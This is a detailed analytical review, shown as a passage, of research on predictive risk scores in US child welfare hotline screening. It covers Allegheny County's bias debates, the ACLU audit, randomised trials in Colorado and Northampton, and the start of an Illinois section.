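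Later research provides little evidence about screeners who learned the job with the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed referrals up to September 2019 and could tell individual screeners apart, but had no information about their backgrounds. They found that screeners differed less from one another in how they treated Black and white families after the tool arrived. That comparison covered 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 calls both before and after August 2016, so it excluded everyone hired later.

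The tool has been in use for ten years, and child protection agencies lose staff quickly, so few of today's screeners are likely to have worked without it. The newer screeners in Cheng and Chouldechova's study worked alongside people who had done the job before the tool. In interviews, workers described talking with colleagues about surprising scores, including a 19 that nothing in the allegations seemed to explain. New screeners can still do that, but their colleagues have probably never made the decision without a score either.

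## Allegheny County: the dispute over race, poverty and disability

People arguing over whether Allegheny County's tool is fair often confuse two questions. One is whether the score is biased, meaning that it overstates how dangerous some groups of families are. The other is whether the county's decisions are more or less biased than they were before staff first had the score in August 2016. Decisions could become fairer even with a biased score, if staff were more biased without it. They could also become less fair with an unbiased score, if staff followed it for some families and ignored it for others.

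Both questions are hard to answer because race and poverty affect which families people report to the hotline. Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population, but about half of referrals involve a Black child, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. Some of that difference may come from poverty, which raises the risk of maltreatment, and some from biased reporting. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a study of Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19% of that difference. A gap in investigation rates therefore doesn't prove that screeners are biased, and fair screening wouldn't remove bias elsewhere.

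### Records that exist mainly for poor families

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, sat with the county's call screeners in late 2016 while researching her book *Automating Inequality*. Wired published an excerpt, *A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families*, in 2018.

Her main objection is that the county's data warehouse records parents who get therapy or drug treatment through a public programme but not those who pay a private clinic. Two families with the same troubles can therefore get different scores. A critic's letter in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018) quotes her conclusion that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". Youth Today's *Pittsburgh Misuses Big Data to Target Poor Children for Foster Care* (2018) reports that, by her count, a quarter of the variables in version 1 measured poverty directly and another quarter measured contact with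 child welfare or juvenile justice.

The county called key parts of the excerpt inaccurate. It said that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, compared with similar families without benefits. In a published reply, Eubanks (2018) pointed out that benefits therefore seemed to raise the scores of the other 55%.

Neither percentage shows how much poverty affects a family's score. Even if receiving benefits lowered the score, people on benefits are more likely to have other public records that raise it. The effect of the poverty variables also depends on their weights, not just their number. Eubanks had asked for the weights, but the county and the developers refused to release them.

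The two sides agreed on a good deal. Erin Dalton, who then ran the county's data office, told Eubanks that "we definitely oversample the poor" and that all the county's data systems were biased, but that the data could still help protect children. The county defends the tool by comparing it with what staff would do without it. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), Allegheny County DHS agreed with its ethics reviewers that not using a more accurate tool would raise ethical problems of its own. That argument is reasonable if the tool is more accurate about danger to children. Eubanks objects that a model can predict the agency's future involvement well because the agency already watches poor families more closely.

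Version 2 dropped the benefits data, which removed the most direct form of the problem, but it kept the jail records and some behavioural health records.

Eubanks also argued that the tool had a high error rate, since staff threw out 30% of the highest-risk referrals "as baseless". But closing a referral without an investigation doesn't show that it was baseless. Fewer than half of the children who score 20 later enter care, which is better evidence of the score's limits.

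### The ACLU's audit of the model's design

In 2021 the county released the weights and training data to a team that included researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. Marissa Gerchick and colleagues published the results in 2023 as the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*. They examined an updated form of version 2. The county had moved to version 3 by the time they published, but they believed several of the same design choices still applied.

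One of these choices was to give each household a single score. When the auditors scored children individually, the scores of Black and non-Black families were distributed similarly across most of the scale. When they labelled whole households by the county's rules, 33% of Black households fell under the high-risk protocol, compared with 20% of other households. Larger families don't explain the whole difference, because Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children. The developers had mostly reported the model's accuracy for individual children. On the household scores that staff see, the model was sometimes less accurate and the racial differences in its errors were sometimes larger.

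Another choice was to use records that never expire. Two of the model's variables record whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, and a parent can't do anything to remove that history. Among referrals from 2010 to 2014, the jail variable applied to 65% of Black households and 40% of the others, and the probation variable applied to 27% of Black households and 9% of the others.

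The auditors then retrained the model without some of the data. Leaving out all the "ever in" variables reduced the AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737, and leaving out the juvenile probation data had the same effect. The auditors conclude that including such data was a policy choice, since the model predicted almost as well without it.

However, the AUC is a rough guide here because it averages over the whole range of scores. It can stay almost the same even when a different set of families reaches the threshold of 18. Among referrals with five or more people, the model would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of the others. Removing the "ever in" variables reduced this gap only from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6, evidently because the remaining variables contain much of the same information.

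The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023, but neither the county nor the tool's designers ever responded, according to the ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*. The county generally defends the tool on the grounds that staff can override the score. Dalton, by then director of human services, argued that nobody should have to make about 15,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information", according to the NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*.

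Families have less opportunity to object. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh family lawyer, told the Associated Press in 2022 that many people don't know the county uses the tool. She argued that families should have a right to everything in their file.

### Disability and the Justice Department

The version the ACLU audited used three variables from behavioural health records: whether the child had such a record, whether the alleged perpetrator had one, and how long ago a parent last used behavioural health services. These variables can reveal a disability, because American law counts many mental health conditions as disabilities.

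The auditors found pairs of people in the county's data who were identical on everything the model used except the alleged perpetrator's behavioural health history. Those with a history scored 0 to 3 points higher. Three points could raise a family's score from 15 to 18, where the default is to investigate. Leaving out the behavioural health data made almost no difference to the model's AUC.

The comparison shows that a record of treatment raises some families' scores, but not whether it raises them too much. Some untreated or severe conditions make it harder to look after a child. But the record shows only that someone used a public service, and a parent who is getting help may be safer than one who isn't. Parents who know about the score might also avoid treatment.

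In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were looking into whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities. No finding, settlement or lawsuit appears to have become public, so the inquiry isn't evidence for either side. The county's point that staff can override the score is weaker for disability than elsewhere, because the screen doesn't show which records produced the score, and so a screener can't easily discount three points added for a parent's therapy.

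### What the score would have decided alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared what staff did between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if every decision had been based on the score alone. In the hypothetical case, the county investigated all neglect referrals with a score of 15 or more and no others. The county then sent the researchers better data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculation.

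| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Staff using the score, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Score alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff using the score, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool, corrected data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

In both versions, using the score alone would have produced more than twice the gap that staff decisions did. The size of the difference depends partly on the cut-off. The researchers chose 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as staff carried out, but in the corrected data it would have screened in 58% of children, while staff screened in about 47%. A much stricter rule, investigating only children with the "mandatory" label, would have produced a gap of 11.7 points (32.5%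 against 20.8%), still larger than the staff's.

The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original data, the score matched later events more often than staff did (51.0% against 46.5%), but in the corrected data it matched them slightly less often (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is more accurate.

Screeners may have noticed the score's bias and corrected it, but they also had other reasons to depart from the score. In interviews, five caseworkers said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. One described a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals, and believed that the dentist hadn't reported the family because the boy was white. Most of those interviewed thought the tool scored families with long public records too high. One caseworker wanted to close a referral about a boy whose family scored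 20, because he was already in custody and there was no use in investigating.

But the gap would have shrunk even without any such correction, because almost any disagreement with a score that separates two groups brings them closer together. One supervisor said that reducing the gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". In the original data, staff closed about 31% of the referrals of Black children that the score would have screened in, and about 35% of those of white children, so they were no more likely to reject a high score for a Black child. They also investigated many low-scoring children of both races. If staff had disagreed with the score at the same rates for both races, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to about 5, less than the 9 that remained.

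Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is theoretical, because the county never designed the tool to work without people. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that some critics fear an agency may one day automate the decision to save money. The comparison also matters because, if staff come to follow the score more closely, as they seem to have done with the high-risk label since 2019, their decisions would reflect more of the score's racial gap.

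The comparison still doesn't show whether introducing the tool made decisions fairer, which requires a comparison with what staff did without it. In the corrected data, the gap barely changed, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 after. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post for the university research lab GroupLens, one of the researchers asks how a score that was more unequal than the staff's own decisions could lead them to more equal ones.

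### The 2019 evaluation

The county commissioned Stanford University to evaluate the tool independently. The evaluators compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) lists a smaller racial gap in opened cases among the main findings. Investigators opened cases for more white children, while staff screened in slightly fewer Black children. Much of the narrowing therefore came from greater involvement with white families, which is an improvement only if those families needed it.

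The evaluators themselves concluded, more cautiously, that staff had become moderately better at choosing which children to screen in and slightly worse at choosing which to screen out. They found no large or consistent differences between racial groups in these effects, although the improvement in targeting investigations lasted for white children and faded for Black children.

Before August 2016, the share of referrals that staff screened in was already falling, and it was falling faster for Black children. The tool "largely halted" this decline. If the decline had continued, the racial gap might have narrowed without the tool, perhaps by more.

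At the same time, the county narrowed its rule requiring a home visit before screening, from households with a child under seven to those with a child under four. Repeat referrals after a screen-out rose among children aged four to six, probably because of this change. Call screeners, who had mainly gathered information, also began to recommend decisions to their supervisors. An evaluation that compares the periods before and after the launch measures the combined effect of all these changes.

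### The 2026 study

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a much longer period, with 79,725 neglect referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. They classed a referral as Black if it involved at least one Black child, and as white if it involved a white child and no Black children. Their estimate of the tool's effect is the change in the gap between the two groups:

change in gap = (Black after − white after) − (Black before − white before)

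This method cancels out anything that changed both groups' rates equally. It assumes the gap between the groups would otherwise have stayed the same.

| Black–white gap | Before the tool | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in, all neglect referrals | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Screened in, after adjusting for the type of referral and the score | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Screened in, scores of 18–20 only | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |
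| Child removed within three months | 3.5 points | −1.7 points |

For removals, the researchers could check the assumption against referrals alleging abuse, which the county must investigate whatever the score. The gap in removals after those referrals hardly changed. The estimate is still imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to no change. A simpler comparison without the abuse referrals gives a fall of 1.9 points with much less uncertainty, but that fall could reflect other changes that affected Black and white families differently.

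Investigators don't see the score, so the tool could affect removals only by changing which families they visited. The racial gap in removals could have narrowed because the county removed fewer Black children, more white children, or both. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool mainly led the county to investigate more high-risk white families.

They also tried to separate justified differences from unjustified ones by comparing children with the same potential for future maltreatment. By this measure, referrals involving Black children were about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation before the tool was introduced and 6 to 7 points more likely afterwards.

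### Why the default seems to matter more than the number

The gap in screening fell most among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where the protocol makes investigation the default. If the score alone had changed screeners' judgement, its effects would probably be clearer at lower scores too, where screeners see the score but have no default decision. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found a similar pattern in a later evaluation, published in 2023. After October 2019, investigations rose sharply under the high-risk protocol but hardly changed for high scores without it.

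An invented example shows how a default to investigate can narrow the racial gap in investigation rates. Suppose staff investigate 60 of every 100 high-scoring Black families and 50 of every 100 high-scoring white families. The default then leads them to investigate 60% of the families whose referrals they would have closed. This adds 24 Black families and 30 white families, for totals of 84 and 80, and the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 4. The same rule has more effect on white families because staff had been closing more of their referrals.

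The same default can still widen the gap across all referrals, because a larger share of Black families has high scores. If 33% of Black families and 20% of white families are in the high-scoring group, the default adds about 79 investigations per 1,000 Black families and 60 per 1,000 white families. The overall gap grows by about 2 percentage points, even though staff now treat high-scoring families more equally. But in Allegheny County the overall gap fell, because the estimated gap also narrowed among families with lower scores.

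Critics of the score and defenders of the decisions can both be right. The score can rate Black households as high-risk more often, partly because of unequal records, while the default makes staff treat families with the same score more alike.

The default is a less complete explanation because the software fault kept the mandatory label off the screen for most of the early referrals that should have carried it. The default could not have worked where staff did not see the label, so some of the early change may have had another cause, such as closer attention to family records. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals, which is hard to reconcile with De-Arteaga and colleagues' 2022 reanalysis. In their original study, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no sign that staff were more willing to follow the score for one race than for the other.

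### How far to trust the improvement

Two of the study's three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county. They still work with the county, and both disclose interests in a data consultancy. These ties are a good reason to check the study closely, but not to dismiss it. Its methods are explicit, and other researchers can ask the county for the data.

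The overall gap fell sharply when the county introduced the tool and then partly rebounded, so the average fall of 3.3 points overstates how much the gap had narrowed by the end of the period. The reduction lasted among the highest scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that they know of no other changes to the county's process at the launch, but the county's 2019 summary describes several, including changes to home visits and screeners' duties that could have affected Black and white families differently.

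The size of the fall in the gap also depends on when the baseline starts. Stapleton and colleagues found a fall of only 0.7 points from a baseline starting in 2015, compared with 3.3 points from one starting in 2010. In their longer series, Rittenhouse and colleagues saw no consistent narrowing before the tool was introduced, which is some evidence against the idea that the gap was already closing. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts children and the other counts referrals.

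The study also reports that false negatives fell by 22% for white referrals, from 15.0 to 11.7 per 1,000, and by 11% for Black referrals, from 30.2 to 27.0 per 1,000. The absolute drops were almost the same, and the percentages differ because the rate for Black referrals started about twice as high. After the change, false negatives were still more than twice as common for Black referrals.

A "false negative" here is a referral that staff closed, involving a child whom the county removed within six months. This leaves out children whose harm never came to the county's attention. It also makes some improvement almost automatic. Suppose a family is heading for a removal whatever the screener decides. If the default leads staff to investigate, the family no longer counts as a false negative, even if the child is no safer. Earlier investigation may well have protected some of these children,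 but the measure can't show how many.

False positives also fell. The share of referrals that staff investigated without finding grounds for the allegations dropped from 24.8% to 20.2% for Black referrals and from 21.7% to 17.8% for white ones. This is better evidence that fewer families went through needless investigations, though it depends on investigators' judgements. When the researchers instead counted every investigation without a removal as a false positive, false positives fell among low and medium scores but rose among the highest. Under the default, staff investigated more families that the county later separated, but also more that stayed together.

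The county presents the results more favourably. Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* states that the tool is reducing racial disparities and cites an 83% fall in the screening gap for the highest-risk referrals, whereas the published 2026 estimate for that group is 65%.

Rittenhouse and colleagues warn other agencies not to assume the same results, especially if their tools have no default. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a county where workers saw a score without a default, and the racial gap narrowed mainly among low-risk children.

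## Trials in which some American caseworkers saw a score and others did not

Allegheny County gave its score to every call screener at once, so anyone estimating its effect has to guess what the screeners would have done without it. Comparisons between counties have a similar weakness, because counties that adopt a model may differ from the rest in other ways, and county totals don't show who looked at a score or what they did next. A 2024 study by the sociologist Martin Eiermann used aggregate data from 121 American counties. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, it found that predictive models had no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments, and that racial gaps narrowed but interventions in poor families may have increased.

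Researchers can learn more from a single agency whose workers see a score for some families but not for others. Recent studies in four counties come close to this design, and three of them used a randomised trial.

### A Colorado county that hid some of the scores

For *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills ran a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. Families were randomly assigned to have their scores available or not, and a family kept its assignment if it was reported again.

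The same screening teams handled both groups. About six workers met in the morning and heard the allegation read aloud, and then one of them, usually the supervisor, looked up the family in the tool. The screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child in some families, with the highest score most prominent, and no score for the other families. The team then talked until everyone agreed on whether to investigate.

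The model estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years, mostly from the household's earlier contact with the agency. It did not use the new allegation. No score triggered a default decision. Teams could choose not to look at the score, but they recorded one in their notes in 73% of the cases where one was available. The investigators who later visited the families did not have access to the tool.

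Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records from across the state, which don't depend on the agency's decisions. They counted several kinds of visit that can suggest abuse or neglect, such as those for injuries, emergencies and illnesses that ordinary care could have prevented, and combined them into a "harm index". They left out visits in the first 30 days, when an investigator might send a child to a doctor.

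Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 34 fewer per 1,000 children. Their harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower. Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not scores were available, and the number of removals didn't measurably change.

The injury estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 3 to 65 fewer visits per 1,000 children. If the score had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Much of the benefit also seems to have come from a small number of children. Access to scores cut the number of children in the worst 1% of the harm index by two-thirds, with roughly 14 children in that group with scores and 33 without.

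### Why the estimate fell from 29% to 21%

In the January 2025 version of the paper, the fall in injury visits was 29%, based on the 3,431 children who entered the trial in its first year. There were two reasons to leave out children who entered later. The hospital data ended in June 2022, so the last children to enter had only a few months in which an injury could appear. And from 30 March 2022 the county let teams see every family's score, including the scores of families in the comparison group.

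But Grimon and Mills had not included this restriction in the plan they registered before the trial, and the February 2026 version uses all 4,681 children. The children who entered last show no benefit, which lowers the average. That could mean the score helps but the benefit takes time to appear, or that the first-year result was partly luck. The smaller figure is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on a restriction the researchers added later. They had not planned the harm index in advance either, though other ways of combining the visits give similar results.

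The randomisation also had faults. The tool's developers ran it, and a coding error overwrote some families' status, so the researchers dropped 238 children. An attempt to correct the error moved another 80 from the comparison group to the group with scores. It also made large groups of siblings with no recorded mother more likely to have scores available. Grimon and Mills adjusted for this last problem. When they made the most pessimistic assumption about children who had switched groups, the fall in the harm index shrank to 0.041 and was no longer statistically significant.

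### How teams could do better without following the score

Teams investigated high-scoring children at about the same rate with the tool as without it, so a higher rate for these children does not explain the result. They also investigated the same share of children overall, but apparently chose different ones.

The main evidence is that children whose referrals the teams closed later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen scores. This suggests that teams with scores were better at recognising families they could safely leave alone. Among the children whom teams did investigate, investigators found an injury on about 11% when the team had scores and 6% when it didn't. The investigators hadn't seen the scores, so they had no obvious reason to look harder for injuries in the first group.

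Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a long history and let them think about what the model left out. If a family has a score of 17, its past is clearly troubled, and the team can move on to whether the new report describes anything worse. The teams' notes offer some support for this. When teams could see scores, the share of notes containing words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" rose by about 4 percentage points, from 65%. The share that mentioned siblings or custody rose by a similar amount, from 59%.

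These changes in wording are small, and some may result from the procedure, since a team that has just heard a score for each child is more likely to mention the siblings. A stronger clue is that almost all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have worked as a reminder to think about the family's history.

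Their explanation also requires investigations to protect children quite well. Teams closed about 70% of referrals, and random assignment had made the two groups of families similar. If the closed cases were less dangerous by 0.06 standard deviations, the investigated ones must have been more dangerous by about 0.14. Yet harm fell by 0.05 across all children, so the investigated children must have ended up slightly better off than those in the comparison group. An average investigation would therefore have had to prevent about 0.17 standard deviations more harm when the team had scores, a third of the gap between children in foster care and everyone else. That is possible, but it is a large effect to get from changing which families are visited, and chance may have inflated some of these estimates.

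### Fewer investigations of low-scoring Black children

Teams that did not see the scores investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. The gap was largest, at about 43 points, among children with below-median scores. Access to the scores removed nearly all of that gap.

A low score may have made workers reconsider a first impression, but the evidence comes from very few children. The trial included 170 Black children, so each group had only a few dozen with low scores. Across all scores, the racial gap fell by 13 points, which is not statistically significant. The finding about low scores is not significant either when Grimon and Mills use the full scale, as they had registered in advance, instead of splitting it at the median. It also loses significance when they use hospital records as well as the agency's own to identify Black children.

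They found no measurable rise in harm among Black children, but a sample this small could easily miss one.

### Northampton County: more removals among the highest scores

In Northampton County, supervisors saw the score later, when deciding which cases under investigation needed closer attention. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report the trial in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*. It covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months and randomized whether a supervisor received a score along with the usual case records.

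Supervisors who saw scores placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for that group. Little changed for lower-risk children. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

Because the scores were shown at random, they must have caused the extra removals, apart from ordinary sampling error. It is much harder to say whether those removals were right. The fall in later referrals suggests that they were, but removal itself could explain part of the fall, because a child in foster care is no longer at home, where a neighbour might notice a problem and report it.

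Suppose each group has 100 high-risk children, and 40% of those who stay at home are referred again. If supervisors without scores remove 10 children, 36 of the other 90 will be referred again. If supervisors with scores remove 15, 34 of the other 85 will be. The group with scores has two fewer children referred again because supervisors removed five more children, even though those who stayed at home are no safer.

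One way to judge the extra removals would be to divide the score's effect on some independent outcome, such as injuries, by its effect on removals:

effect per extra removal = (injury rate with scores − injury rate without) / (removal rate with scores − removal rate without)

This works only if the score affected injuries solely through removals. In Northampton County it also led to more services, so a fall in injuries might come from a parent's drug treatment rather than foster placement. Even a correct estimate would be an average, so it could hide that removal saved some children from serious harm and that others who were removed would have been safe at home.

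Counting injuries also misses much of what a removal does to a child. A fuller test would track the children's health, schooling and contact with their parents for years. It would also help to know how many of the extra placements ended quickly, or how often judges refused them, though a judge relies largely on evidence from the agency seeking the removal.

Good targeting would produce more removals at the top of the scale and little change elsewhere, but so would defensive practice, in which supervisors act on a high score to protect themselves. The trial can't separate the two. Showing the score to people who influence removals also risks the feedback loop that Allegheny County tries to limit by not showing investigators its score.

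### Douglas County: what workers said about the scores

Results like these don't show the conversation itself, but Eiermann and colleagues were able to read it in Douglas County, Colorado. The county had built its tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide, with the Centre for Social Data Analytics, Vaithianathan's research group in Auckland. The tool uses 460 facts from child protection and public benefits records. At the time, a score of 20 meant a 35% chance of removal within two years, and scores below 9 meant a chance of less than 5%.

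The county randomly assigned screening teams to work with or without the score, and filmed some of their meetings. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 referrals, some of which had scores. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each referral. They formed an initial view from the family's history and the new report before looking up the score.

Some teams made a game of guessing the score before they saw it. When the score matched their view, they said it made sense and moved on to the next referral. Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated them. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another thought middling scores were useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, but nobody discussed it.

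Workers took more notice of very high and very low scores, but still seldom changed their minds. One team closed a referral about a boy with a score of 19 because one worker thought the number didn't reflect the details of his home life, such as his having soap to wash with. A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, a worker who saw a 16 urged the team to reconsider some cuts that might have come from abuse or from scratching. In the other, a team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another open referral, but after seeing a 20 it alerted the colleagues handling that referral.

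Ignoring the middling scores was mostly sensible. The estimated chance of removal rises steeply near the top of the scale but differs much less in the middle, and it doesn't determine whether a report legally needs an investigation. The teams also had good reason to give any score limited weight, because they had just read most of the history used to calculate it and would have been counting the same records twice.

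The teams' treatment of disagreement is harder to defend. It was reasonable to examine a surprising score more closely, because a disagreement means that somebody may have made a mistake, but the teams usually looked for the mistake in the model and not in their own reasoning. Eiermann and colleagues saw no case in which workers questioned a score that agreed with them, although a model that relies too much on old records does so whether its score supports or contradicts the team.

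Some of the workers' explanations were also wrong. For example, they attributed scores to parents' criminal records, which the tool didn't use. The staff had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they hadn't read the materials or didn't know which records the model used, so they could easily find a plausible reason to dismiss a score.

This is a fairly mild form of confirmation bias. A score that agreed with the workers changed no decision, so the main danger was that it ended a discussion too early. The transcripts don't show what happened to the children, so it is unknown whether dismissing the other scores hurt any of them. The workers may have been right about the boy who scored 19 for reasons that had little to do with their criticism of the tool.

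Eiermann and colleagues found no statistical link between scores and decisions across the transcripts, but their sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. Their estimate is compatible with the odds of an investigation being about three times as high for a child who scored 20 as for a child who scored 1. In the larger Douglas County trial, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, teams that saw scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals than teams that did not, which is consistent with the two changed decisions.

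Workers also knew that they were on camera, and the tool was new. Their habits may have changed since then.

### A county with scores only in the morning

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county whose computer system could display scores in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. The county introduced its tool in December 2021. The data covered October 2020 to September 2023 and included about 130,000 records, each for one child in one referral. Nobody assigned families to morning or afternoon sessions at random, but the time of a session has no obvious connection with how dangerous a family is.

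Haim and Vaithianathan report that the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals and had no clear effect on higher-risk ones. The effect was strongest in the first months and then faded, even though teams consulted the tool more often over time. They suggest that workers either absorbed what they had learned from the score or stopped paying attention to it. The model may also have become less accurate as reporting patterns changed after the pandemic.

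The evidence is weaker than the number of records suggests. The paper's summary describes a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch, which would cancel out any constant difference between the sessions. But according to the paper's discussion of its limits, unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. The main calculations instead compare decisions made with and without the tool, using 6,845 records.

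The results of those comparisons depend on which cases are included. In a sample of 12,243 records from after the launch, teams that used the tool screened in 46% of children, and teams that didn't screened in 39%. In the 6,845 records, before any adjustment, teams that used the tool screened in a smaller share than teams that didn't. Morning sessions also received a different mix of allegations and reporters from afternoon sessions, and facilitators could choose whether to consult the score.

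After adjustment for these and other differences, use of the tool was associated with an investigation rate about 9 percentage points lower in the "low" band and almost as large a fall in the "medium" band. The rate hardly changed in the "very low" band, so the effect doesn't simply grow as risk falls. Haim and Vaithianathan also report that low-risk families were more likely to get the gentler, less formal type of assessment, which is true of the unadjusted figures. After full adjustment, families in the low band got fewer of these assessments and about as many formal investigations.

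The paper reports a small rise in removals within 75 days, from 0.13% of children to 0.36%, or about 10 children in one group and 16 in the other. Teams may have been more likely to consult the tool about worrying cases, which could explain some of the rise.

A separate comparison gives some evidence that the display affects decisions. The screen coloured each score by risk band, and Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just above and just below each boundary, where the estimated risk is almost the same. Most boundaries made no difference, but referrals just inside the red ("very high") band were more likely to be investigated than those just below it, in orange ("high"). Like the Douglas County teams, these workers seem to have noticed the extreme scores.

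### Comparing the four counties

| Study | Stage of decision | Who saw the score | Default | Outcome measured | Result | Authors' ties to the developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Better Together* | Screening | Teams, for families selected by chance | None | Hospital visits and investigations | 21% fewer injury visits; same number of investigations | Trial was part of the developers' research programme; developers ran the randomisation |
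| *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* | Investigation | Supervisors, for cases selected by chance | None described | Removals, services and later referrals | More removals and services at highest risk; fewer later referrals | None named in the abstract |
| Eiermann and colleagues | Screening | Teams selected by chance, after an initial view | None | Team discussions | High scores changed two decisions | None of the authors helped to develop the tool |
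| Haim and Vaithianathan | Screening | Morning teams | None | Screening and type of investigation | Small falls among lower-risk referrals, which faded | Vaithianathan belongs to a centre that develops such tools |

Ties to the developers don't consistently go with favourable results. Vaithianathan's own paper reports small effects that faded, while Grimon and Mills, who describe themselves as independent of the developers, report a large benefit. But Grimon and Mills relied on the developers for the scores and the randomisation, so it would be valuable for people with no such connection to repeat their trial.

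In the two Colorado screening studies, teams saw the score at different points. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, workers looked it up after hearing the allegation and before their main discussion, and it seems to have influenced what they talked about. In Douglas County, workers saw the score after they had reached a view, and they mostly defended that view. This pattern is consistent with confirmation bias, though the counties and tools also differed in other ways.

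These studies measured how workers responded to a working model with ordinary prediction errors. None deliberately gave workers wrong scores, so they can't replace the evidence from Allegheny County's software fault. They are evidence against the idea that workers at the screening stage generally follow the score alone. The Northampton County supervisors responded more strongly to high scores, but that trial doesn't show how they weighed those scores against the rest of the file.

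### Would a default have helped?

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that an agency could investigate every high-scoring referral unless the team gives a reason not to, much as Allegheny County does for its highest scores. They argue that workers may otherwise stop using the score. They add that the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did, though removal is the outcome the model was built to predict.

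Grimon and Mills tested the likely benefit of a rule that would send an investigator to every child who scored 20. They looked at children with that score whose referrals the team had closed without an investigation. When teams had no scores, these children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so the rule would probably have reached some children in serious danger. When teams could see the scores, the index was only 0.1 standard deviations above average, so the rule would have added little. The difference between the two figures is uncertain because few children were in this group.

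The researchers also compared the teams' decisions with a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores and nobody else. Even on assumptions that favoured the model, this rule did no better than teams who had seen the scores, and it would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children. The comparison assumes that closing a case the workers had chosen to investigate would never hurt a child, so automation could do worse in practice.

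A default could still help in an agency where workers have stopped looking at the score. But in the county that Grimon and Mills studied, teams closed the referrals of some children with high scores, and those children later did about as well as the average child in the comparison group. A default would have sent investigators to many of their families.

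## Illinois, Oregon and New York City: too many alerts, a withdrawal and undisclosed scores

The Colorado screening teams saw a score during a meeting, where they had the referral and some time to discuss it. Illinois sent its scores to frontline caseworkers as alerts, whose wording implied that thousands of children would probably die or suffer serious injury. Oregon gave a score to hotline staff, as Allegheny County had, and withdrew it after four years. New York City uses a score to choose which investigations its senior staff should check, and doesn't show it to anyone working on the case.

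### Illinois: thousands of children at "90 percent" or more

Eckerd Connects, a non-profit that ran child welfare services in Hillsborough County, Florida, developed a tool there called Rapid Safety Feedback. The tool compares a child's case with past cases in which children died or suffered severe maltreatment. In Illinois, Eckerd and a for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, ran it on the state's electronic files and gave each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100.

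Eckerd recommended giving the scores to experienced staff trained on the model, who would reread the files of high-scoring children and work with the caseworkers to make sure the children were safe. But in Illinois the alerts went to frontline caseworkers who had no training on the system, according to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017).

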